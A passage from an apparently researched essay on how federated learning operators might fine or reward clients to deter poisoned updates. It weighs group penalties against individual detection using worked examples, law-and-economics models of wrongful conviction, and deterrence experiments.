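| Clients whose row and column both fail | 1 | 0.129 | 1.15*g* | 0.15*g* |
| Clients the detector names | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.11*g* | 0.056*g* |

If an attack is worth $1,000, the fine on whole groups has to be about $1,630, and each honest client loses about $630 on average. The detector lowers the fine to about $1,110 and the average loss to about $56.

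The fine falls by only a third, but the honest client's loss is 11 times smaller. The fine depends on the difference between *q* and *φ*, while the loss depends only on their ratio, since *φg*/(*q* − *φ*) equals *g*/(*q*/*φ* − 1). Honest clients benefit more from a detector that rarely accuses them than from one that catches every attacker. For example, a detector that misses half of all attackers and flags 5% of honest clients would need a fine of 2.22*g*, which is more than the group penalty, yet honest clients would lose only 0.11*g*, less than a fifth of their loss under the group penalty.

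Even with the detector, about half of those fined would be innocent, because honest clients outnumber attackers by 19 to one in this example.

No fine works if the operator is as likely to flag an honest client as an attacker. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) has a similar condition in a more general model, where a client's payoff falls in proportion to its rate of detected violations. The analysis requires this rate to be strictly higher for harmful behaviour than for some honest alternative.

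### When other clients attack anyway

With group penalties, *φ* depends on what everyone else does. In the same example of 100 clients in groups of ten, the numbers change as follows for a client deciding whether to attack:

| Other clients that attack | Chance that an honest client pays | Smallest deterrent fine | Honest client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | *g* | 0 |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.10*g* | 0.10*g* |
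| 5 | 38.6% | 1.63*g* | 0.63*g* |
| 10 | 63.3% | 2.72*g* | 1.72*g* |

If nobody else attacks, a perfect group test is as good as perfect identification, and better than the detector with 5% errors. But under group testing, attackers that ignore the fine make attacking more attractive to other clients. A fine of 1.2*g*, for example, deters a client when at most one other client attacks, but not when five do, because honest clients are then fined too often for others' attacks.

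*How does the probability of wrongful conviction affect the standard of proof?* describes a similar effect in criminal law. When courts sometimes punish one person for another's crime, each offence raises everyone else's risk of being punished. Members of a group might restrain one another to reduce that risk, but Chapkovski found collective sanctions ineffective overall in a laboratory experiment (*Strike one hundred to educate one*).

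A grid has the same weakness in a milder form. Checking each client separately, for example with a proof that its update is within a size limit, avoids this because one client's attack can't make another client's proof fail.

### Why punishing the innocent encourages the guilty

A missed attacker weakens deterrence, and so does a false accusation, because it makes honesty less rewarding. The economist Ivan Png derived this result in 1986, and *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) illustrates it with a $50 fine. If courts convict half of all offenders, the expected fine is $25, so the law deters anyone who would gain less than $25 from the offence. If courts also convict 10% of innocent people, staying honest costs $5 on average, and the law deters only those who would gain less than $20.

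Lando (2006), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, objected that this depends on the kind of mistake. A court can punish someone for an offence that never happened, such as speeding when the speed gun was faulty, or it can punish the wrong person for a real offence. Someone who commits a crime can still be wrongly convicted of somebody else's. If guilty and innocent people bear that risk equally, it gives nobody a reason to commit a crime or to refrain from one.

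An honest client in a failed group seems to fit Lando's case, since the attack was real and another member carried it out. But the objection's success depends on how the operator charges fines. If each member of a failed group pays one fine, an attacker pays nothing extra when a second member attacks. Only honest members are worse off because of another member's attack, so deterrence does fall. Garoupa and Rizzolli make the same point about courts, arguing that Lando's result never holds if the risk of punishment for another person's crime applies only to people who have escaped conviction for their own.

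The operator could instead charge every member one fine per attacker in the group. Attackers and honest members would then pay equally for other members' attacks, and a fine of *g* would be enough, as Lando's argument implies. But the operator can't tell from a pass-or-fail test how many attackers a group contains. Honest clients would also lose 0.45*g* on average, because their nine partners include an average of 0.45 attackers.

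Garoupa and Rizzolli's main reply to Lando is that convicting the wrong person usually lets the guilty one go. In their example, if 10% of both guilty and innocent people are convicted of someone else's crime, the chance of a rightful conviction might drop from 50% to 40%, and the law again deters only those who would gain less than $20. This reply applies to FedGT's count rule, under which an innocent client can take an attacker's place among those flagged, but not to group penalties, which fall on the attacker along with everyone else.

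False accusations do further damage when the penalty is a loss of reputation. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* presents a model in which frequent wrongful convictions make a criminal record less informative. This reduces deterrence, even for mistakes that earlier work had found harmless. With groups of ten, only 12% of flagged clients are attackers, so a flagged hospital's partners would have little reason to shun it, and the penalty would shrink.

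### Students, theft and a €10 fine

Real courts seldom learn which of their verdicts are wrong, so the effect of each kind of error is hard to measure outside a laboratory. In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence*, Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) ran two experiments with 192 students in Milan. Each student decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner. Everyone then went through a check with known error rates, and those who failed paid a €10 fine. Thieves kept the money they had stolen, so without errors they would end up where they started.

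In the first study, 48 students made the decision under several combinations of errors:

| Chance that an honest person pays | Chance that a thief escapes | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 29.2% |
| 0% | 50% | 81.3% |
| 50% | 0% | 86.5% |
| 25% | 25% | 77.1% |

In the model, *q* − *φ* is 1 in the first row and 0.5 in the others. The errors therefore raised the smallest deterrent fine from €10 to €20, while the actual fine stayed at €10.

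The second study gave 144 other students one decision each. 75.0% of students stole when thieves had a 50% chance of escaping, and 91.7% stole when honest people had a 50% chance of paying the fine. Wrongful punishment seemed to do more harm than letting thieves escape, although the average profit from stealing was €5 in both cases.

Rizzolli and Stanca traced the difference to the sums at stake. The students in these two groups started with €10. When honest students might be punished by mistake, refraining left them with either €10 or nothing, while stealing guaranteed €10. When thieves might escape punishment, refraining guaranteed €10, while stealing could raise it to €20. A cautious person cares more about the step from nothing to €10 than about the step from €10 to €20. Two further groups had these stakes swapped by changing the starting amounts. Among students who started with nothing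 and might escape punishment, 94.4% stole, compared with 77.8% of those who started with €20 and might be punished by mistake. Between groups with the same stakes, the kind of error made no significant difference.

This is good evidence that people respond to false punishment as well as to missed offenders, but weaker evidence of how much a realistic error rate would matter. The errors were large, and the fine only just cancelled the gain from theft, so any error made stealing profitable. Rizzolli and Stanca did not test whether a €20 fine would restore deterrence. A hospital's management may also think about a large fine differently from a student deciding about €10.

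Later experiments differ on whether wrongful punishment or missed punishment is worse. Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, used a game in which players contribute to a shared pot and pay fines for holding money back. This game resembles federated learning more closely than theft does, since everyone benefits from what the others contribute. The two errors reduced contributions equally, but players offered to pay more to prevent wrongful punishment. Their wish to protect their own income fully explained this preference, as the model would predict for honest clients.

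*Hard labor in the lab* (Rizzolli and Tremewan, 2018) gives less support to the case against false punishment. It compared fines with a tedious task, dragging 96 sliders on a screen to their midpoints. The smallest share of people stole when the punishment was the task and the procedure tolerated more wrongful punishments in order to catch more thieves. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that such a regime may express stronger condemnation of stealing. But those who did steal took more, so the total amount stolen hardly differed between regimes.

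Rizzolli and Stanca's students knew the exact error rates, while clients would have to form their own beliefs about *q* and *φ*. *Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) describes an experiment in which enforcers chose higher detection probabilities when sanctions were higher, but potential offenders did not expect this. An operator that improves its detector and raises its fine can't assume that clients will notice the better detector.

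### Which honest clients leave first

False accusations also affect clients that would never attack. Rizzolli and Stanca cite the legal economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, who pointed out that judicial errors discourage people from taking part in socially desirable activities. Risk aversion strengthens this effect. Federated learning is such an activity, and a hospital that finds the risk of a false accusation too high can train its own model instead.

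The hospitals with the best data may be the first to leave. They can already train decent models on their own, so the shared model may add little, and a small expected fine would then make them leave. The opposite could be true if the operator pays for data quality. Many detectors also flag hospitals with unusual data more often. If such a hospital has a 30% chance of a false flag instead of 5%, a fine of 1.11*g* costs it 0.33*g* on average, six times the average cost to other honest clients. It may also be the only hospital with images of a rare disease. Ma and colleagues' concern about high-quality clients is therefore reasonable, but they have no data on which clients a penalty would drive away.

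Under group penalties, when honest clients leave, the expected loss also rises for those who stay. If 20 of the 95 honest clients leave and all five attackers stay, an honest client's chance of sharing a group of ten with an attacker rises from 38.6% to 46.3%. The smallest deterrent fine rises to 1.86*g*, and the expected loss rises from 0.63*g* to 0.86*g*. That could drive out clients that were willing to stay when the expected loss was lower.

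The operator could offset the average loss by returning the fines to all clients. Suppose it collects 1.63*g* from everyone in a failed group and gives each of the 100 clients 0.63*g*. Honest clients then break even on average, and each attacker has a net cost of *g*. The payment doesn't weaken deterrence because a client receives it whether or not it attacks. This is a serious answer to the participation problem if clients are indifferent to risk and equally likely to share a group with an attacker. In any one round, though, an honest client either gains 0.63*g* or loses *g*, which cautious institutions may not accept. The operator also can't restore a lost reputation as easily as it can return money.

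Rewarding clients instead of fining them does not by itself protect honest clients from other clients' attacks. Under the payment rule in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026), a client earns more when its labels match a peer's, after a deduction for matches expected by chance. Suppose two labels are equally common and honest clients get 10% of them wrong. Two honest clients then agree 82% of the time, but an honest client agrees with a malicious peer that flips its labels only 18% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%. If 20% of clients are malicious, an honest client's expected margin over chance falls from 32 to 19.2 percentage points, a 40% cut. Telling the truth provably remains worthwhile as long as fewer than half of the clients are malicious, but the honest client still earns less because of its malicious peers.

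### Whom a penalty cannot deter

In the model, the client that pays the fine is also the one that chose to attack. This assumption doesn't fit Ma and colleagues' threat model well, because there an attacker controls the malicious clients. If an intruder has taken over a hospital's system, the intruder gets *g* but the hospital pays the fine, so raising *F* has no direct effect on the intruder's decision.

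A fine might still persuade the hospital to protect its system. Suppose that spending $10,000 a year would cut the chance of a takeover from 5% to 1%, and that the operator decides once a year whether to fine the hospital. To make the spending worthwhile, the fine would have to be about $278,000 with the detector from the first table, or about $407,000 with penalties on groups of ten. False accusations would then cost a secure hospital about $14,000 a year under the detector and $157,000 under group penalties, both more than the security measures. Requiring the measures as a condition of joining would probably be cheaper.

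A faulty device does not make choices either. A fine can encourage its owner to maintain it if the owner can notice the fault. Otherwise the fine only adds to the cost of taking part. Exact identification is useful here simply because somebody has to know which device to repair.

An attacker with an outside sponsor responds to incentives, but the attack's payoff *g* may be larger than any fine the operator can collect. If the operator can collect only a $1,000 deposit from each client, the detector deters attacks worth up to $900, and the group penalty deters those worth up to about $614. Neither deters a client whom a competitor offers $5,000. Some formal models exclude outside sponsors. In *A Bayesian Incentive Mechanism for Poison-Resilient Federated Learning* (2025), a client's utility is the server's payment minus the client's costs, with no term for money from anyone else.

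Exclusion and a bad reputation do little to deter attackers that can rejoin under a new name. They lose only their deposit and the cost of registering again. This is a much bigger problem with anonymous phones than in cross-silo training, where a hospital can't easily rejoin as a different hospital.

For all these attackers, the deterrence argument for exact identification is weak, but the argument for sparing honest clients is stronger. Attackers that ignore penalties keep making their groups fail, so a group penalty would keep penalising the honest clients grouped with them without changing the attackers' behaviour.

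Exact identification can also help the operator limit the damage. Rizzolli and Tremewan note that some theories of punishment justify prison and banishment as ways to prevent further harm, which doesn't require the offender to respond to incentives. *DROP* (2025) describes a defence that reduces a suspicious client's influence on the model as its penalty score builds up over several rounds. This can work against a compromised hospital or a broken camera as well as a deliberate attacker, and the other clients in its groups can keep contributing. It won't stop an attacker that returns under a new name with a clean score, so the server still has to test the updates in every round and discard the sums that fail.

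## When could punishing the whole group be justified?

Teachers sometimes punish a whole class for one pupil's prank, and governments impose sanctions on countries that harbour terrorists. The economists Miceli and Segerson (2004), in *Punishing the Innocent along with the Guilty*, worked out when an enforcer does better this way than by looking for the culprit. (A law journal published the paper in 2007.)

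In their model, exactly one member of a group of *n* has committed an offence. The enforcer can investigate and fine a single suspect, who is the offender with probability *p*, or skip the investigation and fine everyone. Suppose first that the aim is fairness after the fact, which here means that the offender pays a fine in proportion to the offence. The benefit of fining the offender an amount *F* is *B*(*F*), which rises until the fine fits the offence and then falls. Each dollar taken from an innocent person costs society σ dollars, and the investigation costs *c*. The net benefits are:

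- Fining one suspect: *pB*(*F*) − (1 − *p*)σ*F* − *c*
- Fining the group: *B*(*F*) − (*n* − 1)σ*F*

A group fine always reaches the offender and costs nothing to investigate, but *n* − 1 innocent people pay it too.

### One attacker among four

Suppose one of four clients has sent a harmful update. Let the benefit of fining it be 2*F* − *F*²/1,000, which is greatest at a fine of $1,000, and let each dollar wrongly taken count as a loss of 20 cents. If the enforcer chooses the best fine for each approach, the results are:

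| Who pays | Best fine | Net benefit before detection costs |
|---|---|---|
| All four clients | $700 | $490 |
| One client picked at random | $700 | $122.50 |
| One suspect, guilty with probability 50% | $900 | $405 |
| One suspect, guilty with probability 80% | $975 | $760.50 |

Fining all four is worth exactly four times as much as fining one at random. Miceli and Segerson prove that if fining a random member of a group does any good on balance, fining all *n* members does *n* times as much. The group fine also beats a detector that is right half the time, since even a free detector would have to be right about 57% of the time to match it. The 80% detector is worth using only if it costs less than $270.50.

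The group fine does much worse if innocent people's losses count for more. If each dollar they lose counts as 70 cents, the best group fine is zero, while the 80% detector is still worth $666 before costs. The group fine also does worse in larger groups. With ten members and the original 20 cents, the best group fine is $100 and its net benefit is only $10. With eleven members, no group fine is worth imposing. But detection also gets more expensive as groups grow, so Miceli and Segerson find no general rule about whether larger groups make one approach better than the other.

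They think this explains why group punishment was common in ancient societies, which had no police and valued revenge. The Code of Hammurabi, for example, let a robbery victim who couldn't identify the robber claim compensation from the city. A federated learning operator may have an equally poor detector, but it has less reason to want revenge and mostly wants to prevent the next attack.

### Why the group fine loses its lead when the aim is deterrence

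For deterrence, Miceli and Segerson assume that one member of the group might commit an offence and knows the penalty in advance. This person gains *g* from the offence, where *g* varies according to a probability distribution *Z*, and commits it if *g* exceeds the expected fine. Each offence does harm *H*. The net benefits become:

- Fining one suspect: ∫ [*g* − *H* − (1 − *p*)σ*F*] d*Z*(*g*) − *c*, taken over all *g* above *pF*
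- Fining the group: ∫ [*g* − *H* − (*n* − 1)σ*F*] d*Z*(*g*), taken over all *g* above *F*

Each integral adds up the consequences of the offences that the fine fails to deter. (Counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society is standard in this literature, though controversial.)

Suppose one of four clients attacks, and the enforcer either fines all four $1,000 each or picks one at random and fines it $4,000. Under both policies, the attacker expects to pay $1,000 and the innocent clients together lose $3,000 on average. If a detector picks the attacker 80% of the time, a fine of only $1,250 gives the same deterrence, and the innocent clients together lose $250 on average. Group punishment can never do better than individual punishment in this model, because an enforcer with a useless detector can still pick at random.

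This argument requires a client that can pay $4,000. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners & Scapegoats*, examine what happens when it can't. In their model, the enforcer chooses how many people to punish. Their example is a group of 200 protesters, one of whom has done $500 of damage. If the enforcer ignores the harm to innocent people, it can get the same deterrence by fining all 200 protesters $500 each, 50 chosen at random $2,000 each, or one chosen at random $100,000. If nobody can pay more than $2,000, it has to fine at least 50 of them.

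A cap on fines is realistic in federated learning, where an operator may be able to collect only a deposit. With four clients and deposits of $1,000, a perfect group test deters attacks worth up to $1,000, the 80% detector deters those worth up to $800, and fining one client at random deters those worth up to $250. The best economic argument for group penalties as a deterrent is that when the operator can't raise the fine, it can make up for poor detection by fining more clients.

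Dillbary and Miceli don't recommend this. They worry that it tempts enforcers who discount the harm to innocent people, as they believe happens with mass arrests and police checkpoints. An enforcer who ignores that harm and can impose fines at no cost would spend nothing on detection. When Dillbary and Miceli include the harm, the best policy is to raise the fine and shrink the punished group until either the fine reaches its cap or only one person is left. An operator that keeps the forfeited deposits would have even more reason to stop shrinking the group early.

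### Several attackers, faulty tests and clients who can leave

Both models have a single offender. If two of the four clients in the earlier example are attackers, fining all four is less unfair, since only two innocent clients pay. The net benefit of fining all four also rises from $490 to $1,620. Naming two suspects who are each 80% likely to be guilty yields slightly less, $1,521, even if detection is free. But random grouping tends to spread attackers out. In the example with 100 clients, five attackers and groups of ten, punishing whole groups flags about 7.3 innocent clients for every attacker, and the net benefit is only about $72 per attacker.

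Having several attackers also weakens deterrence. An honest client may be punished for another client's attack, so it has less to lose by attacking, which can't happen with a single potential offender. In the previous section's example, with five other attackers, a $1,000 deposit deterred attacks worth up to $614 under group penalties and $900 under individual detection. This reverses the group fine's advantage under a cap. Dillbary and Miceli say their model can also cover several culprits, but they ignore this effect because they consider it "probably very remote for most people". That may be true of crime in a large population, but a client in this example has a 38.6% chance of sharing a group with an attacker.

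The models also assume that the punished group contains the offender. If one in five failed groups is clean, the best fine on all four clients falls to $600 and its net benefit falls 41%, to $288. The suspect named by the 80% detector is then guilty only 64% of the time, but the net benefit of fining that suspect falls only 25%, to $570. False alarms reduce the benefit of a group fine more because its main advantage was that it was certain to reach the offender.

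Finally, Miceli and Segerson assume the group's size is fixed. Members of a family or residents of a city can't easily leave to avoid a fine, but a hospital can withdraw from the training.

### When everyone's conduct affects the total

Group penalties look better when every member might misbehave and each member's conduct affects the result. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies workers whose employer can't observe their individual effort. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), set out the argument for group penalties, which also applies to hospitals deciding how carefully to label their data.

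Suppose four hospitals share a model, and each hospital that labels carefully spends $100 and adds $200 to the model's value. If they split the value equally, a careless hospital saves $100 and loses only $50, its quarter of the missing $200. No way of dividing the full value gives every hospital enough reason to be careful. Because the group can't tell who was careless, it would have to cut every hospital's share by at least $100 to deter carelessness, and those cuts total at least $400, which is more than the $200 lost.

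A group penalty solves this. The operator pays each hospital $150 if the model is worth the full $800, and nothing otherwise. A careless hospital now saves $100 but loses $150, so all four take care and nobody is penalized. But the operator must be willing to withhold the money. If one hospital is careless and the four share the remaining $600, each still gets $150, so the threat doesn't deter carelessness.

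The scheme also fails if one hospital is careless regardless of the payment, because the model's value then can't reach $800 and the other three have no reason to spend $100 on labelling. A single attacker that ignores penalties would have the same effect. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when members dislike risk.

Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which became a journal article in 1988, applied this idea to farms that drain into the same river. The regulator can measure the total pollution, *x*, but not each farm's share. If *x* exceeds a target *x̄*, farm *i* pays

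*tᵢ*(*x* − *x̄*) + *kᵢ*.

Below the target, the fixed penalty *kᵢ* disappears and the first term becomes a subsidy. If a kilogram of pollution does $10 of damage, setting *tᵢ* at $10 makes each farm bear the full cost of every kilogram it adds. With four farms, the regulator collects $40 for $10 of damage, but no farm can free-ride.

The regulator can also use the fixed penalty alone, which is closer to a pass-or-fail group test. If a precaution costs a farm $500 and improves the chance of meeting the target by five percentage points, the penalty has to be at least $10,000, by the same reasoning that gave the smallest deterrent fine *g*/(*q* − *φ*) in the previous section. The penalty must be larger when a member's conduct has less effect on the chance of failure, and one client in a large group may change it very little. The regulator also needs to know each farm's costs and its effect on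 the river. Segerson notes that farmers can escape the scheme only by leaving farming, which limits how heavily the regulator can charge them.

Experiments give mixed support to these schemes. In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpizar Rodriguez, Requate and Schram (2004) had Costa Rican students and coffee mill managers play pollution games. Fining everyone and fining one player at random worked equally well, as Miceli and Segerson would predict. Both usually led to efficient results, though less often than theory implied. In *Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy*, neither kind of fine led players to the efficient outcome, and experience made them cut pollution even less. A scheme of taxes and subsidies worked more often.

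*Collective Incentives and Cooperation in Teams with Imperfect Monitoring* (Mengel, Mohlin and Weidenholzer, 2018) studied a setting closer to that of a server that sees only sums. Players knew the group's total exactly but had only noisy signals of what each member had contributed. When they could commit to punishing the whole group if the total fell short of a target, they cooperated more than with no punishment, and more than when they punished one another based on the noisy signals. But in Chapkovski's experiment, players who could punish their peers cooperated less under collective sanctions than under individual ones, apparently because people disapproved of collective responsibility. The results may differ because Mengel and colleagues let players commit themselves to the punishment. That arrangement would suit a consortium better than a server that imposes its own rules.

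### Members who can watch or choose one another

Holmstrom's and Segerson's schemes work even if members know nothing about one another. Dillbary and Miceli summarise a different justification, from the legal scholars Saul Levmore and Daryl Levinson. Members of a group often know things that the authorities don't, and the threat of a shared penalty gives them a reason to prevent offences and identify offenders. Old English law, for example, made villagers pay for a robbery if they failed to find the robber.

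Members who can choose their partners can also keep out bad risks. The Grameen Bank lends to villagers whose creditworthiness it can't judge. It lets them form their own small groups, in which each borrower guarantees the others' loans. The guarantee gives borrowers a motive to avoid unreliable partners, and their knowledge of one another's businesses helps them do so.

The group fine becomes more attractive if the group sometimes turns in the offender. Suppose the four clients in the earlier example, each threatened with a $700 fine, would turn in the right member half the time, and the offender would then pay $1,000 alone. The net benefit would rise from $490 to $745, almost matching that of the 80% detector without the detector's cost.

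But members can escape the fine by handing over anyone, guilty or not. Miceli and Segerson point out that without independent evidence, their choice may be no better than a random pick. In earlier work on civil liability, Dillbary showed that shared liability can encourage those who know the culprit to lie or collude.

The size and lifetime of the group matter too. Miceli (2013), in *Collective Responsibility*, argues that offenders can hide in large groups, where nobody has much reason to investigate, while members of small, close-knit groups protect one another. He concludes that group punishment works best in groups of moderate size that don't last long enough to build loyalty.

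### What clients can see of one another

Clients in groups of ten that a server reshuffles every round have nothing to report about one another, though such groups seem to fit Miceli's description. Secure aggregation hides each client's update from the other clients and the server, and the server chooses the groups, so a client can't watch its partners or avoid them. In SAFELearning, clients don't know everyone in their group. Phones drawn from a pool of millions have no other way to get information about one another.

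Publishing the group's sum would hardly help. An honest client could subtract its own update and see that something was wrong with the rest, but it would learn only that the attacker was another client, and the attacker could also claim that someone else was responsible.

A large enough fine would push group members to clear themselves by revealing their updates. Once all but one had revealed theirs, the operator could work out the last member's update from the group's sum. The operator would then have identified the attacker by making honest clients give up their privacy. Clients could keep their updates private by giving zero-knowledge proofs that the updates obey a rule, but an operator that can demand such proofs can penalise the client that fails, without threatening the group.

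Without such disclosures, shared penalties can't make clients police one another. SMTFL's shared scores help the server find attackers over many rounds, but this works because each client's partners change, not because those partners have a reason to intervene.

### A consortium that vets its members

Hospitals in a consortium can learn about one another without seeing any updates. Before training starts, they can inspect one another's labelling procedures, software and security, and refuse to admit a hospital that won't allow an inspection. Shared liability gives them a reason to do this carefully.

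Suppose four hospitals form a group, the group test is perfect, and each hospital is fined $100,000 if any of them sends a harmful update during the year. If each partner has a 5% chance of a security breach that leads to such an update, a hospital with no risk of its own still has a 14.3% chance of paying the fine. If audits cut each partner's risk to 1%, that chance falls to 3.0%, so the hospital would be willing to spend up to about $11,300 a year on auditing its three partners. Under individual fines, its only financial reason to audit them would be to protect the model. The consortium could get much of the same benefit by making audits a condition of membership, without fining anyone for a partner's breach.

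Letting hospitals choose their own groups would strengthen the incentive, as it does for the Grameen Bank's borrowers. The least trusted hospitals could also end up grouped together, so fewer honest hospitals would share a group with an attacker. But a hospital with unusual data might struggle to find partners, because its honest updates can make a group fail its test. Attackers could also join the same group and make their changes cancel out, which random assignment makes harder.

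Shared liability can also discourage reporting. Miceli cites the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen's argument that a company liable for its employees' crimes may avoid looking for those crimes, because an investigation could expose the company to punishment. A hospital that discovered a breach at a partner would have a similar reason not to report it if the report triggered a fine on the whole group. The consortium could waive the fine for members who promptly report a breach and supply evidence that an auditor can check.

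If the purpose is to pay for the damage, members could treat their shared liability as insurance. Miceli reports that Levinson describes some group liability this way, with each member paying a premium in proportion to its risk, so nobody is wrongly punished. For example, four hospitals could contribute to a fund that pays for retraining a damaged model. Premiums that didn't reflect each hospital's security would weaken the hospitals' incentive to prevent a breach, so the consortium would still need the audits.

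## What should happen to a client once it is named?

Ma and colleagues leave penalties to a separate incentive scheme, a set of rules for turning findings about clients into payments, fines, lost deposits or lower reputations. Proposed schemes mostly penalise individual clients, but the kinds of evidence they use vary widely.

### From a detection score to a fine

*FIFL* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a scheme in which the owner of a training task shares its profit with helpful clients and fines harmful ones. Each client sends a gradient, from which the servers calculate the change to the model. The scheme then has four steps.

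1. The servers check each gradient against test data, discard those that look like attacks, and record a pass or a fail.
2. They turn each client's record of passes and fails into a reputation.
3. They measure the distance between the client's gradient and the combined gradient. A client beyond a threshold distance has made a negative contribution.
4. A smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain, combines reputation and contribution into a payment or a fine.

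Gao and colleagues illustrate this with three clients:

| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks passed, out of six | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Reputation | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Distance from the combined gradient | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Contribution | 0.4 | −1.2 | 0.6 |
| Payment | 1.4 | −3.6 | 1.6 |

The first step relies on an approximation, which Soltani, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning*, explain. If *w* is the model, *η* the learning rate and *L* the loss on the test data, client *i*'s gradient *gᵢ* lowers the loss by about

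*L*(*w*) − *L*(*w* − *ηgᵢ*) ≈ *η*∇*L*(*w*) · *gᵢ*.

The servers can calculate ∇*L* once and compare every client's gradient with it, which is much quicker than testing a separate model for each client. But the servers need individual gradients, so FIFL can't work from group sums.

The penalty falls on one client, but the test behind it can mistake unusual data for an attack, like the distance tests described earlier. Suppose the combined gradient is (1, 1) and the threshold for the squared distance is 1. A typical hospital with a gradient of (0.8, 1.2) has a squared distance of 0.08. A hospital that mostly treats a rare disease might have a gradient of (1, −0.5) and a squared distance of 2.25, so it would pay a fine for correct data. The reputation step doesn't correct this, because such a hospital can also fail the first check in every round.

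The threshold can also be too lenient. In one test, Gao and colleagues varied the share of data that an attacker poisoned and set the threshold at 20%. A client that poisoned a tenth of its data would still have earned a reward.

Huang, Talbi and colleagues (2020), in *An Exploratory Analysis on Users' Contributions in Federated Learning*, found that a fixed threshold may not work. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with four clients, up to three of which changed some of their labels at random. One of their measures, influence, is the model's accuracy with a client minus its accuracy without that client. Honest clients generally had higher influence than attackers in the same run. But when three attackers changed half of their labels, the honest client's influence was about the same as that of attackers who changed only 10%. If the threshold were low enough for the honest client to be paid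 in the first case, the attackers would also be paid in the second.

### Taking a deposit

An operator that holds deposits can fine a client without having to collect the money afterwards. *BlockFLA* (Desai, Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu, 2020) describes a deposit scheme for backdoors discovered only after training. Clients send their updates to a private blockchain and publish a hash of each one on a public blockchain, so an update swapped later wouldn't match its published hash. When someone reports a backdoor, a detection algorithm examines the stored updates. If it confirms that a client planted the backdoor, the other clients share that client's deposit; otherwise the accuser loses its own.

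This rule strongly discourages false accusations, but it may discourage true ones too. Suppose *n* clients have each deposited *D*. An accuser who is right with probability *p* gains *D*/(*n* − 1), its share of the forfeited deposit, and an accuser who is wrong loses *D*. Accusing someone pays only if

*p* ≥ (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The accuser would have to be 99% sure in a federation of 100 clients, but only 75% sure in a federation of four hospitals. An accuser that also benefits from a cleaner model might accuse with less certainty, but in a large federation most clients would do better to wait for another client to take the risk.

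Bao, Su and colleagues (2019) made a similar promise a year earlier in *FLChain*. Their system replaces the server with a blockchain, pays honest clients according to their contribution, and is meant to detect malicious ones promptly and punish them heavily. *Federated Learning Meets Blockchain in Edge Computing* (2021) describes a similar scheme that rewards whoever detects misbehaviour and compensates the clients affected by it. Compensation makes sense for group penalties too, since the honest members of a failed group have lost a round's work.

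More recent schemes tend to confiscate deposits only for faults that a computer can check. In *AuditFL* (Balla and Lalis, 2026), a client locks up a deposit to reserve a place in the round. It loses the deposit if it never publishes an update, if nobody can retrieve the update, or if the update has the wrong format. Otherwise it gets the deposit back, even if the update was useless.

Rewards depend on quality instead. One rule they suggest gives client *j* the score

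*sⱼ* = max(0, *Δⱼ*)*wⱼ*,

where *Δⱼ* is the improvement its update makes on the coordinator's validation set and *wⱼ* reflects how much data it has, up to a limit. The client then receives a share of the reward pool equal to *sⱼ*^γ divided by the sum of every included client's *s*^γ. With a pool of $140, scores of 3, 2 and 1, and γ = 2, the payments are $90, $40 and $10.

A client whose update makes the model worse scores zero and earns nothing, but keeps its deposit. This sensibly limits how much an honest client can lose to an uncertain quality test. However, a clumsy attacker also loses only the cost of taking part, and an attacker whose backdoored model does well on the validation set gets paid. Balla and Lalis state that their system is not a complete defence against poisoning. An honest client can still lose its deposit if its internet connection drops before it publishes.

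The evidence is stronger in *ZK-HybridFL* (2026), where a client loses half its stake if its update fails a zero-knowledge proof. A client's stake determines its influence on the model and grows at a rate of 0.05 with each accepted update. In a simulation with a mix of adversarial and lazy clients, this kept accuracy at around 88%, compared with 72% for a plain average. But if the rate means 5% growth, a client that fails once because of a software fault will have half the influence of an equally active client for the rest of training, since both stakes grow by the same percentage.

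Collusion is harder to check than a failed proof. In *FLAI Protocol* (2026), clients help score one another's updates. Participants forfeit their reward for invalid inputs, and lose part of their stake when their scores appear to boost one another. Two honest hospitals with similar patients might show the same scoring pattern as two colluding attackers.

*Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale* (2025) includes what amounts to a group penalty. If a round fails its safety checks, the buyers get their money back and no contributor earns anything. Individual participants lose part of their stakes only for provable faults in running the protocol. For example, they lose 30% for an invalid proof that the sum is correct. Withholding payment for a useless model is fair to the buyers, but an attacker that can make a round fail can cancel everyone else's pay.

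### Reputations that rise and fall

A reputation score lets the server wait for more evidence before it takes drastic action. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Framework with Post-Quantum Secure Aggregation* (2026), 20% of clients started reversing their gradients in round 10 of 100. Their reputations fell from 1.0 to below 0.3 by round 30, while honest clients stayed above 0.85. Some attackers temporarily regained reputation around rounds 40 to 50 by sending honest updates.

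The scheme updates each client's reputation with a moving average that gives the old reputation a weight of 0.9. Suppose a good round scores 1 and a bad round scores 0. The new reputation is 0.9 times the old one, plus 0.1 after a good round. An attacker at 0.3 would need 15 good rounds to return to 0.85, so it can't quickly erase a long record of attacks. But a client that attacks once every ten rounds would move between about 0.85 and 0.94, which is within the range of the honest clients in the experiment.

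*Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) points out that an attacker can build up trust before it attacks, and that attackers can give one another good ratings if clients grade their peers. Reputation therefore works best against a client that misbehaves often and gives little protection against one serious attack late in training.

A client can be paid less without being accused of poisoning. *MURIM* (2025) bases part of a client's reward on how consistently it follows privacy rules and how promptly it responds. A hospital with a slow connection would earn less, but its partners would have no reason to think it dishonest. Operators would do well to keep such deductions separate from penalties for misconduct, so that a single reputation score doesn't mix slow equipment with suspected sabotage.

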